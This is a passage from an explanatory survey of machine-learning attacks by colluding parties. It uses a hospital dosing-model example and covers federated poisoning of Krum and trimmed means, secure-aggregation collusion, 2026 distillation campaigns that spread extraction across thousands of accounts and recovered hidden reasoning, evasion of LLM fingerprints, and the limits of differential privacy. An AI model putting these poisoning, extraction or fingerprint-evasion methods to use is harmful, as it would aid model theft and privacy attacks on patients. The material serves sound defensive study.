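Krum's limit comes from its proof, which requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. The proofs for all three rules also assume that honest updates are reasonably alike. If one honest clinic treats unusual patients, Krum may never select its update, and the trimmed mean may repeatedly drop it, even if nobody attacks. The company then loses information about the patients it knows least about.

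#### Seeing the honest updates

The four clinics had to choose their value carefully for Krum to select it. If they had sent −0.10 instead of 0.10, their group would have been too far from the honest updates, and Krum would have selected 0.95 or 1.05. Attackers who can see all 16 honest updates can calculate the best value in advance, but those who see only what their own four clinics would honestly have sent have to guess how widely the other updates are spread.

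Fang, Cao and colleagues compared these situations in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), usually with 20 malicious clients out of 100. The attackers estimated which way honest training would move each parameter, then crafted updates to push it the other way. The attacks greatly increased the errors of models trained with Krum, and also harmed those trained with the median or the trimmed mean. Attackers who saw only their own clients' data generally did less damage, but often still did a lot.

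*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) also varies whether the attackers know which rule the server uses. One of its attacks doesn't require this knowledge. The attackers start from the average honest update and move as far from it as they can while staying no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the dosing example, the four clinics would send 0.25, at the edge of the honest group, and Krum would select 0.65. The paper reports that its attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as the strongest earlier ones.

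Colluding clients help each other by adding votes and by using their genuine data to better estimate what everyone else will send. Sybils without data of their own can only add votes.

#### How many malicious clients are realistic?

To control a fifth of the clients, an attacker needs four clinics in a group of 20, but 200 million phones in a system that trains on a billion. For this reason, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argued that attackers in large deployments could realistically control about 0.1% of clients if they only poison data, and about 0.01% if they also control what the clients send. At these shares, attacks meant to ruin accuracy did little harm, even against simple defences such as norm bounding, in which the server shrinks any update above a set size.

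Sampling explains part of the difference. If 0.01% of the phones are malicious and the server picks 100 phones for each round, about 99% of rounds will include no malicious phones. If 20% are malicious, each round will include about 20 of them.

Norm bounding also makes the number of malicious clients more important. If the server caps each update at size C, m malicious clients out of n can contribute at most mC/n to the average, so a single client can't make up for missing partners by sending a larger update.

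The 2022 result doesn't remove the concern for a small group of hospitals, where one dishonest member out of 20 is already 5%. It covers attacks on general accuracy but not backdoors, which may need far fewer clients. It also depends on how hard it is to join. Where anyone can register, faking 100,000 phones may be much easier than hacking 100,000 real ones.

Xie, Fang and Gong studied attackers who use such invented clients in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025). They noticed that earlier attacks often pushed the model in different directions from round to round, so the damage partly cancelled out. Their attackers agree on a direction at the start and keep to it, without needing to know anything about the honest clients. The researchers report that this broke eight recent defences. Attackers still needed enough clients, even though by 2025 they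 had less need to see the honest updates.

### When the server joins the coalition

Clinics may also worry about the server, since a single clinic's update can reveal its patients' records. With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) describes a widely cited version. Every pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, which one clinic adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum.

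The shared random numbers don't cancel if a clinic loses its connection partway through, so each clinic splits each of its secrets into shares and gives one share to every clinic. Any t clinics can then rebuild the secret. Each clinic also adds a private random number to its update. The other clinics help the server remove the private number if a clinic stayed, or the shared numbers if it dropped out. They must never do both for the same clinic, because the server could then read its update.

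A dishonest server could tell some clinics that the target stayed and others that it dropped out. An honest clinic helps with only one of the two, but a colluding clinic helps with both. If c clinics collude, the server is sure to fall short as long as

2t > n + c

With 20 clinics and t set to 14, up to seven clinics can collude with the server without exposing anyone else's update, but with eight the scheme can fail. If the server follows the procedure and only studies what it receives, the limit rises to 13. Raising t to 18 would protect against a dishonest server colluding with up to 15 clinics, but training would stall whenever more than two clinics lost their connection.

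No choice of the threshold t protects an honest clinic if all the other participants collude with the server, because they can subtract their own updates from the total to recover that clinic's update. This is much easier with sybils, which are fake participants that the server creates itself. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*. The threshold therefore protects people only if somebody other than the server checks who the participants are.

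Secure aggregation also interferes with defenses against poisoning such as Krum, the median and FoolsGold, because they compare individual updates, which it hides from the server. Cryptographers have designed ways to compare hidden updates, with added overhead, but a company using the basic protocol has to choose between more protection from a prying server and more protection from colluding clients.

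### Why watching each account separately isn't enough

Dividing extraction queries among accounts weakens a monitor that looks at one account at a time, such as PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019). PRADA measures how far each new query is from that account's earlier queries with the same answer. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary users, but they didn't for the extraction attacks tested, and PRADA detected all of those attacks. However, its statistical test needs a fairly long series of queries from each account, and it never compares queries from different accounts.

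Kesarwani and colleagues had already considered colluding users in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2018), where "MLaaS" means machine learning as a service. Their methods estimate how much one user, or several together, could have learned about a model, based on either the information gained from the answers or how much of the input range the queries covered. Suppose the dosing company investigates any account that covers 25% of the range. Forty accounts that each cover a different 2% would all pass, but together they would cover 80%.

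The company can't easily tell which accounts to combine. All its customers together will probably cover nearly everything, even if none of them are colluding. Checking every possible group isn't feasible either, since 1,000 accounts can form about 8 trillion groups of five. The company first needs some sign that particular accounts belong together, such as a shared payment method.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

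In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Doing it without the owner's permission is a form of model extraction, although the aim is usually to copy valuable skills such as coding, not to reproduce every answer.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added more cases in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas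 chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven Chinese companies from that report.

That month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a separate case in which the target was protected reasoning, the model's working that the company hides from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives figures for the busiest two days. The averages in the table below are simple divisions, but some accounts may have been much busier than others.

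| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 2,800 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

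The Moonshot accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, and the accounts in OpenAI's case averaged about two. A per-account request limit would have to be impractically low to stop them. The Zhipu accounts were much busier, so the number of accounts alone doesn't show how well a campaign is hidden.

#### Who was colluding with whom?

These campaigns can combine Sybils with real partners. A laboratory using thousands of accounts is still a single attacker. But Anthropic also describes commercial services that resell access to its models, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. That service was a partner if it knew what its client was doing, but it was not necessarily colluding if it sold access without asking.

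Some participants apparently didn't know they were taking part. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. The customers would have supplied varied, realistic queries without colluding, and their requests would be harder to tell from normal use because they were using Kimi normally. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, some exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and companies.

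#### Finding the connections

In one example from Anthropic, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but the company became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it also found shared payment methods and closely coordinated timing. According to Exame, a single fixed prompt linked more than 3,500 accounts in the Alibaba campaign described in September.

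An ordinary app may send the same instructions for every customer, so a shared prompt doesn't prove distillation. The evidence is stronger when several signs identify the same group, and when the requests concentrate on skills useful for training a model.

Attackers can also spread their requests across companies, so a developer that connects all of their accounts on its own service may still see only part of a campaign. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes campaigns that used several model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. The agencies recommend that these businesses compare what they see.

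OpenAI fixed a weakness that depended on sharing between users. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI gives its customers the hidden reasoning in encrypted form, and they send it back with their next request. Before the fix, someone who had another user's encrypted reasoning could get a model to reveal it. OpenAI has since strengthened the separation between users and organisations, and encrypted reasoning that works only for the account that received it is less useful to a partner.

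#### How strong is the evidence?

The companies have better evidence that accounts acted together than that a particular laboratory directed them. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared MiniMax's activity with the company's published plans. Anthropic expresses high confidence, but outsiders can't check its records.

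OpenAI was more cautious, linking a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but saying it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The related activity involved more than 15,000 users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware adds that the requests didn't necessarily succeed, and that in July Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

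The published numbers are not always consistent. In June, Anthropic counted 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba. In September, it counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July, but the reports of that claim mention only 3,500 accounts. The periods overlap, so the 3,500 may include only the accounts that shared the fixed prompt.

The dates in the US agencies' advisory are a clearer problem. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. Some of the listed models may have contributed to later versions of V3, but the dates as printed can't be right. This doesn't show that the main accusation is false, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of every detail.

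Some evidence comes from outside the US companies and agencies. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese firms and universities commonly use answers from US models as training data. This makes the accusations more plausible but doesn't confirm any particular campaign. According to the article, distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique.

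It's also unclear how much the campaigns achieved. A count of exchanges doesn't show how many a laboratory used in training or how much they improved its model. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions experts who think distillation alone can't explain how quickly the Chinese models have improved. The accusers have interests of their own, since the US developers compete with these companies and Anthropic presents the campaigns as a reason for restricting chip exports.

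#### Does monitoring across accounts work?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. It also reports a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning, which may be the same measurement, since a 10-fold drop is 90% and a 100-fold drop is 99%.

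Such a figure is hard to interpret, because a company can't count the collection it fails to detect. The measured amount would also fall if attackers got better at looking like ordinary users. Some attackers may also have moved to other companies' models. IBTimes UK cites anonymous sources who say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but no public technical evidence confirms this.

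In a controlled test reported in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test measured whether this kind of request works, not whether OpenAI can find a group of accounts. Blocking the requests may matter more, because adding accounts is of little use if almost every request fails. Attackers can still collect the visible answers, which are also useful for training.

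Connecting accounts also has a downside for honest users, because the company has to examine what its customers do. Xataka reports that in March Anthropic quietly began looking for signs such as Chinese time zones, and withdrew the system after a researcher discovered it. A time zone is weak evidence of collusion because many innocent people share it.

### Comparing fingerprinted copies

A company that gives out copies of its model can put a different hidden mark, or fingerprint, in each. If a copy of the dosing model appears on a website, the mark shows which hospital leaked it. A hospital with one copy may not be able to find the mark, but two hospitals can compare their copies, and any difference is probably a mark.

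Suppose each fingerprint is a row of ones and zeros, and one hospital has 01101 while the other has 00111. By comparing copies, they can find the second and fourth positions, which differ, and change them as they like. They can't find the first, third and fifth, because marks that both copies share look like the rest of the model. In *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, Boneh and Shaw assumed that colluders can alter only the positions where their copies differ, and designed codes that can usually still identify at least one colluder. They also showed that, beyond trivial cases, no code can do this with certainty, so the owner has to accept some risk of accusing an innocent person.

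Boneh and Shaw's codes become very long as coalitions grow. Their length increases roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders, c, so doubling the coalition makes the code about 16 times as long. Tardos later reduced this to the square of c in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, and proved that no code can do better except by a constant factor. His original construction has a length of

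100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up

where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent person. For 1,000 hospitals and at most a 1% chance of accusing any innocent one, ε can be 0.00001. The code then needs 4,800 positions for two colluders, 30,000 for five and 120,000 for ten. Researchers have since reduced the constant of 100.

Tardos's method gives each position its own probability p and puts a one there in each copy with that probability. When a leaked copy has a one in some position, every hospital that also has a one there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and every other hospital loses √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, sharing the rare mark adds three points and lacking it subtracts a third of a point. An innocent hospital's expected score is zero, because 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, while the colluders' scores tend to rise. If more than c hospitals collude, the guarantee no longer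 holds, and the owner may be unable to identify any of them.

#### Fingerprints in language models

The owner of a language model can fingerprint it by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The owner can then check a suspicious online service by asking it the question. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) fitted 24,576 question-answer pairs into a model with eight billion parameters without a significant loss of performance. They chose answers that already had a low but not negligible probability under the model, because training on these disturbs the model less than training on random answers.

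If each copy has its own fingerprint questions, a coalition can find them by running several copies side by side, because only one copy will give an odd answer to each. The coalition can then use the majority's answer or refuse to reply, so adding more unique questions to each copy doesn't help.

Nasery and colleagues instead give each question to a random selection of copies. They tested 2,048 copies and coalitions of three, with each copy having a 24.3% chance of receiving any given question. With 2,048 questions in total, each copy has about 500, and three colluders share about 29 on average (2,048 × 0.243³). The colluders' copies all agree on those 29, so the colluders can't detect them by comparing copies. An innocent copy would have only about seven of the 29. The researchers report that they almost always identified at least one colluder once the total exceeded 2,048 questions.

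Larger coalitions are much harder to catch. For K colluders among N copies and a failure probability of δ, Nasery and colleagues proved that a sufficient number of questions grows in proportion to

2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

The number of questions given by the formula grows about 25-fold from three colluders to four, and about 770-fold from three to five. If the number actually needed grew as fast, five colluders would require well over 100,000 questions in each copy, far more than the researchers managed to fit. But the formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer might be enough.

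An owner might do better by using Tardos's idea of giving some questions to nearly all copies and others to very few. By his formula, 30,000 questions would be enough for five colluders among 1,000 copies, with about 15,000 in each copy on average. Each copy could hold that many, but the scheme would work only if the owner could read the fingerprints reliably. In one of the 2025 experiments, a model with 8,192 fingerprints kept only a little over 60% of them after further training. Nasery and colleagues leave the study of further training combined with collusion for future work.

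They also argue that large coalitions are unlikely, because running K copies for every request costs K times as much. That seems right for colluders who compare answers on each request, but colluders could also merge their copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes merging as a way to dilute fingerprints, and mentions MergePrint, a method that aims to make fingerprints survive merging. Colluders might also compare their copies once, on a large set of questions, and train a new model on the answers that match.

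A single copy-holder may sometimes need no partners. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that some fingerprint questions look like random text, so a service can recognise and block them. It reports a 100% success rate for an attack on one fingerprinting method, ChainHash. Once an owner has used a fingerprint question in public to prove a theft, every other holder can block that question without cooperating with anyone.

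A tracing method also has to avoid blaming the wrong customer. Nasery and colleagues' procedure always selects the copy with the highest score, so an owner would need to set a minimum score for accusations. *NCorr-FP* (2025), which concerns fingerprints in datasets, explicitly aims to identify recipients who collude by averaging their copies or replacing the values that differ, while keeping the risk to innocent recipients low. Checking customers' identities still matters, because one customer who buys three copies under different names counts as three colluders.

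For image generators, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a design in which combining copies produces an unusable model. If it works as described, the owner doesn't need to trace the colluders, because their combined model isn't worth sharing. The design wouldn't stop holders who keep their copies separate and only compare the outputs.

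## Which defences hold against colluding attackers?

Most defences assume that the attacker lacks something, and a partner may be able to supply it. The dosing company could rely on any of these assumptions:

- The training data is clean, or the company can find the bad records. Poison filters depend on this.
- The model's answers contain too little information to help an attacker. A service that returns only labels depends on this.
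- Nobody can see anyone else's data during training. Cryptographic protocols for joint training provide this.
- No single record can change the model much. Differential privacy provides this by adding noise.

A clinic that submits poisoned data violates the assumption that the data is clean, and it can also make a model's outputs more revealing even when they are only labels. Cryptography can keep everyone's records secret during training, but two colluding attackers can still learn what they want from the finished model. A limit on each record's influence is the hardest of the four defences to get around.

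Duddu and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion, including poison filters, fairness constraints and filters on inputs and outputs, but they ran all five of their experiments without any defence. Evidence about which defences hold therefore has to come from mathematical proofs and from tests in which a single attacker took both roles.

### Limiting what one record can do

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm, not of a finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra patient record. A training algorithm M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible models

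P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. If ε is small, the company would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model without that patient. The δ allows for rare failures, and companies usually set it to a tiny value, such as one in a million.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is called DP-SGD:

1. The trainer picks a random batch of records and computes each record's gradient separately.
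2. The trainer shrinks any gradient that is larger than a fixed size C.
3. The trainer adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model.
4. The trainer keeps a running total of the privacy lost and stops before it exceeds the chosen ε.

A poisoner can turn a patient's record into an outlier with a huge gradient, but differentially private training clips that gradient to a maximum norm C and hides it under the same noise as any other gradient. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if every other record in the dataset is poisoned. Tramèr and colleagues, whose poisoning attacks expose individual records, acknowledge that differential privacy also protects people in a poisoned dataset.

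#### What the guarantee means for an attack

Let S be the set of models that would lead the attackers to declare a patient a member. The chance of landing in S is the true-positive rate if the patient was in the data and the false-positive rate if not. The definition then gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table below shows this limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

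| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At an ε of 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but it still allows 99.97%. The company therefore can't rely on the proof at this false-positive rate. A model trained with an ε of 8 doesn't necessarily leak everything, though, since the formula describes the worst case and real attacks may be much less successful.

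For comparison, Tramèr and colleagues' attack identified 59% of members at the same false-positive rate by adding eight mislabelled copies of each target to the training data. Differential privacy with ε below about 6.4 would have ruled out that result.

The limit doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or what they know. Anything that clients compute from a model, without going back to the training data, has the same guarantee as the model. The limit therefore covers a stolen copy, a shared set of query results and the answers collected by a thousand accounts, since they all come from the same model. It also covers a client who has the parameters.

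A partner can still tell the client things that don't come from the model. If δ is zero, the odds that the patient is a member obey

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

Differential privacy with an ε of 1 lets the model multiply a client's odds that someone's record was in the training data by at most about 2.7, with or without a partner's help. A client who starts out 1% confident can reach at most 2.7%. If a partner's information has already raised the client's confidence to 50%, the model can raise it to at most 73%. Differential privacy can't stop a hospital employee from handing over the patient list.

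#### Several records, or several models

The differential privacy guarantee weakens if one person has several records. Each additional record adds another factor of e^ε, so with k records the attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^(kε) times its false-positive rate, plus a δ term that also grows with k. With an ε of 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.27% for one record and 5.5% for four. At seven records it exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the attack.

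The company can fix this by limiting the influence of each patient instead of each record, but it then has to know which records belong to the same patient. If two clinics treat the same person under different identification numbers, they may unintentionally defeat this protection.

For the same reason, differential privacy does little against distribution inference. In the earlier example, a clinic and a client wanted to know whether 100 or 350 of 10,000 patients had a heart defect. The two cases differ by 250 records, so even an ε of 0.01 per record becomes 2.5 for the group. This limit is partly deliberate, since a model that revealed nothing about groups of patients couldn't recommend doses. The protection against poisoning also weakens as the attacker adds more records, so a small ε doesn't rule out a backdoor planted with hundreds of them.

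Clients can also combine answers from different models trained on the same patient's data. In the simplest calculation, the models' ε values add up. If the company retrains every month with an ε of 1, the total for clients who have saved answers from seven versions is 7, which is too high to guarantee any protection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More careful accounting can give a lower total. For 100 models with an ε of 0.1 each, addition gives 10, while a standard theorem gives about 5.9 but increases δ by 0.00001.

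Privacy loss adds up across models, which matters more when the models belong to different companies. Suppose two companies each train a model on the same patient's records, using differential privacy with an ε of 4. A client of either company can identify at most 5.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but if one client from each company share their results, they are limited only by a combined ε of 8. Each company has kept its promise, and may not know that the other has the patient's records. Two clients of the same model gain no such advantage by sharing results.

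#### Who adds the noise?

All of this assumes that an honest trainer adds the noise and keeps it secret. In federated learning, clinics that don't trust the server to do this can each add a share of the noise instead. If c of the n clinics tell the server what noise they added, the server can subtract it, leaving √((n − c)/n) of the noise's original standard deviation. If 15 of 20 clinics collude, half remains, so ε roughly doubles.

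Honest clinics can add enough noise to protect themselves even if most of the others collude, but this reduces accuracy. They still need to know how many of the participants are real, because a server that fills a training round with fake clinics can leave out those clinics' noise.

#### What it costs

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, trained a classifier for small pictures of clothing with an ε of 1.36, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. For a classifier that judged from photographs whether people were under 30, an ε of 2.89 lowered accuracy from 80% to 74%. By the formula above, these settings would limit the true-positive rate to about 0.4% and 1.8%, respectively, at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

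Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) lost far more accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. (The first author is not the Liu who studied attack compositions.) Accuracy fell from 90% without a defence to 57% with an ε of 8 and 30% with an ε of 1. Part of the loss came from other changes they made to use the method, since the same setup without noise reached only 80%. They mention a published result of about 81% at an ε of 8, but it required much longer training than they could repeat for dozens of models.

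### Why encrypted training doesn't stop poisoning

Secure multiparty computation lets several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their records. Cryptographers define its security by imagining a trusted helper who collects each hospital's data, trains the model and returns the result. The real protocol is secure if dishonest hospitals can't learn or do anything they couldn't with the helper.

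But a hospital can lie to the helper. Suppose two hospitals use such a protocol to build the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier. One poisons the data to create a tie that a patient's genuine record would break, then queries the classifier about that patient. The answer reveals whether the other hospital has the record, even though the protocol worked as promised and nobody decrypted anything.

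Tramèr and colleagues therefore question the value of these protocols if hospitals can choose their data freely. The dishonest hospital might also poison the data and leave the query to a client, who never takes part in the protocol.

The hospitals could require a laboratory's digital signature on every record. That would make it harder to invent patients or change their details, but a hospital could still choose which genuine patients to include. A better defence against privacy poisoning is to add differentially private noise inside the encrypted computation. The encryption hides the records during training, and the noise limits what the finished model reveals about each one.

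### Cheaper defences

Companies may not accept the loss of accuracy that comes with differential privacy. Filters, label-only answers and fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy less, but each is vulnerable to a particular pair of colluding attackers.

#### Poison filters against a clinic and a client

Suppose the clinic adds eight copies of a patient's record, all with the wrong dose, so that a client can find out whether the patient was in the data. A filter that looks for repeated records should catch this easily. It would have more trouble with the adaptive poisoning designed for clients who see only labels, because that attack needed fewer than two mislabelled copies per target on average, and one wrong dose looks much like an ordinary clerical error.

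A badly designed filter could help the attackers. Suppose a filter deletes any group of near-identical records with contradictory labels, and an attacking clinic submits eight copies of a patient's record labelled "high" when the right dose is low. If the data also contains a near-identical record correctly labelled "low", the filter would delete it along with the copies.

| Is the patient in the data? | Records the filter sees | Records it deletes | Model's answer |
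|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One "low", eight "high" | All nine | "Low", learned from similar patients |
| No | Eight "high" | None | Probably "high" |

The filter acts only if the genuine record is present, so the client can read the answer from a single label. A filter that kept the majority label would avoid this leak, because it would leave eight "high" records whether or not the genuine record was present. However, it would delete the genuine record and keep the false ones.

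*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) studies leaks of this kind. It shows that removing duplicates before training with differential privacy can invalidate the privacy guarantee, because one record can then determine whether others stay in the dataset. The company would have to include the deduplication step in its privacy calculation.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan left data filtering out of their experiments because earlier research had found that it wasn't robust. Instead, they tried two ways of repairing a poisoned model. Before repair, a backdoor worked almost every time. Further training on clean data reduced its success rate to 10% on the clothing pictures, about the level of chance for ten classes, but only to 57% on the faces. Removing suspicious parts of the network reduced it to 9% on the faces, but only to 66% on the clothing. Both methods target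 backdoors, so these results don't show whether either would undo poison that exposes one patient.

#### Labels only, against the same pair

Hiding the scores makes the client's work harder, and it defeats a partner whose poison works only for clients who see scores.

A partner who adjusts the poison to each target can still get around a defence that returns only labels. This requires extensive testing on shadow models, however, so the defence may be enough against a clinic that has records but little computing power.

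#### Fairness constraints against a poisoner and an attribute attacker

A poisoner who makes a model treat men and women differently can help a client infer someone's sex. The company could respond by penalising such differences during training. When Duddu, Zhang and Asokan did this for the face classifier, the gap in error rates between men and women fell from 28 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 80% to 77%.

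Even when a model's error rates are equal for men and women, its answers can still reveal a person's sex. Suppose there are as many men as women among the patients, and the high dose is right for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A model that always gives the right dose has equal error rates of zero, but someone who guesses "man" for every high dose will be right 60% of the time. A stricter rule could require the model to recommend the high dose equally often for both sexes. The recommendation would then be useless for this guess, but some patients would get the wrong dose.

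Fairness constraints also compare averages over large groups, whereas a poisoner may target one person. The 16 poisoned copies in Tramèr and colleagues' attribute inference attack would barely change those averages, so the constraint would probably miss them. A client with white-box access could inspect the model's internal representations, which a constraint on its answers doesn't cover. Nobody appears to have tested fairness constraints against a poisoner and a client working together.

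### Adding near-duplicates

A poisoner who adds correct copies of a patient's record only makes membership inference harder. To test whether this effect could protect someone, Liu and colleagues took 48 CIFAR-10 images and added eight slightly shifted or distorted versions of each, correctly labelled, to the training data.

They measured the membership attack's advantage, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect attack:

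advantage = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The table below shows the results for the 24 most exposed images. The values marked "about" come from adding the reported changes to the starting value.

| Added to the training data | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 |
| Eight mislabelled copies, as in Tramèr and colleagues' attack | about 0.79 |
| The mislabelled copies and near-duplicates | about 0.21 |
| Near-duplicates only | 0.11 |

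Near-duplicates therefore more than cancelled the poison's effect. They didn't noticeably change the model's overall accuracy or the average exposure of 256 other images.

Liu and colleagues explain this as saturation. Each faithful copy teaches the model a little less than the one before, so the genuine record adds almost nothing after eight. In their simplified model, k copies reduce the difference that the genuine record makes to

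λ(1 + λ) / ((k + λ)(k + 1 + λ))

of its original size, where λ is about 3.5 in their experiments. One copy leaves 64% of the difference and eight leave 11%.

The protection also worked against an attacker who knew about it. The researchers adapted the attack to this defence, and it found 24% of members at a 1% false-positive rate without near-duplicates but about 1% with them, the same as guessing. An attacker who queried the model with all eight near-duplicates of each target did no better, so a partner who leaked them to the client would have been little help. But the researchers didn't let the poisoner respond by adding more mislabelled copies, and they didn't test the poisoning designed for label-only clients.

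They also report that near-duplicates beat every differentially private model they tested on these images. The accuracy comparison is clear, but the privacy comparison is weaker. Advantage can't be negative, so even a useless attack usually scores above zero. If they calculated advantage for each image before averaging, as their description suggests, chance alone would give about 0.13 with the 48 models used for near-duplicates and 0.19 with the 24 used for each level of differential privacy. The private models scored 0.21 to 0.27 for ε between 1 and 16, so much of that could be noise.

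#### Would this protect a patient?

In the experiment, the near-duplicates were present whether or not the original image was. A company would normally have near-duplicates of a patient's record only if it had the record itself, so a client could look for the near-duplicates instead. Liu and colleagues found that increasing the number of near-duplicates per image from one to 16 reduced the advantage for detecting the exact image from 0.09 to 0.01, but raised the advantage for detecting its near-duplicates from 0.12 to 0.48.

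If everyone in the dosing data has heart disease, a slightly altered copy of a patient's record reveals the diagnosis as well as the original does. The method hides which version of a record the company used, which isn't what most patients worry about. Liu and colleagues don't propose the method as a privacy defence.

#### The cost to audits

Writers and publishers can also use membership inference to look for evidence that a company trained a model on their work, but near-copies make that evidence much harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on news articles, some of which had naturally occurring near-copies on other sites. They designed their audit to have a false positive rate of 1%. When the model had trained on near-copies of an article but not on the article itself, the audit wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7%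 of the time. With a single cut-off for all articles instead of one for each, the figure was 61%.

Removing the closest copies and retraining didn't solve the problem. Among articles whose remaining near-copies were less similar, the audit was still wrong more than 90% of the time, though this test used a looser cut-off, meant to allow 5% false accusations. Auditors can correct for the near-copies they know about, but nobody can list every copy of an article on the web. For articles with eight near-copies, the false-accusation rate was 70% when the auditors allowed for one of them, 19% when they allowed for two and 6% when they allowed for four.

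Colluders could exploit this if one of them can add text to the training data. That person could plant near-copies of an article and leave a partner to run the audit and accuse the company. The company could also add near-copies to cast doubt on a genuine accusation. An audit can still show reliably that the model trained on something very similar to the article, which may be enough for some disputes.

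### When one defence makes another attack easier

A defence can also accidentally help an attacker, as a colluder would. Adversarial training protects against evasion by training the model on altered inputs, but it also makes the model fit each training record and nearby inputs more closely. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal found that such defences increased the membership inference advantage by up to 4.5 times. The dosing company might stop an evasion attacker this way but help a client who is trying to identify patients in the training data.

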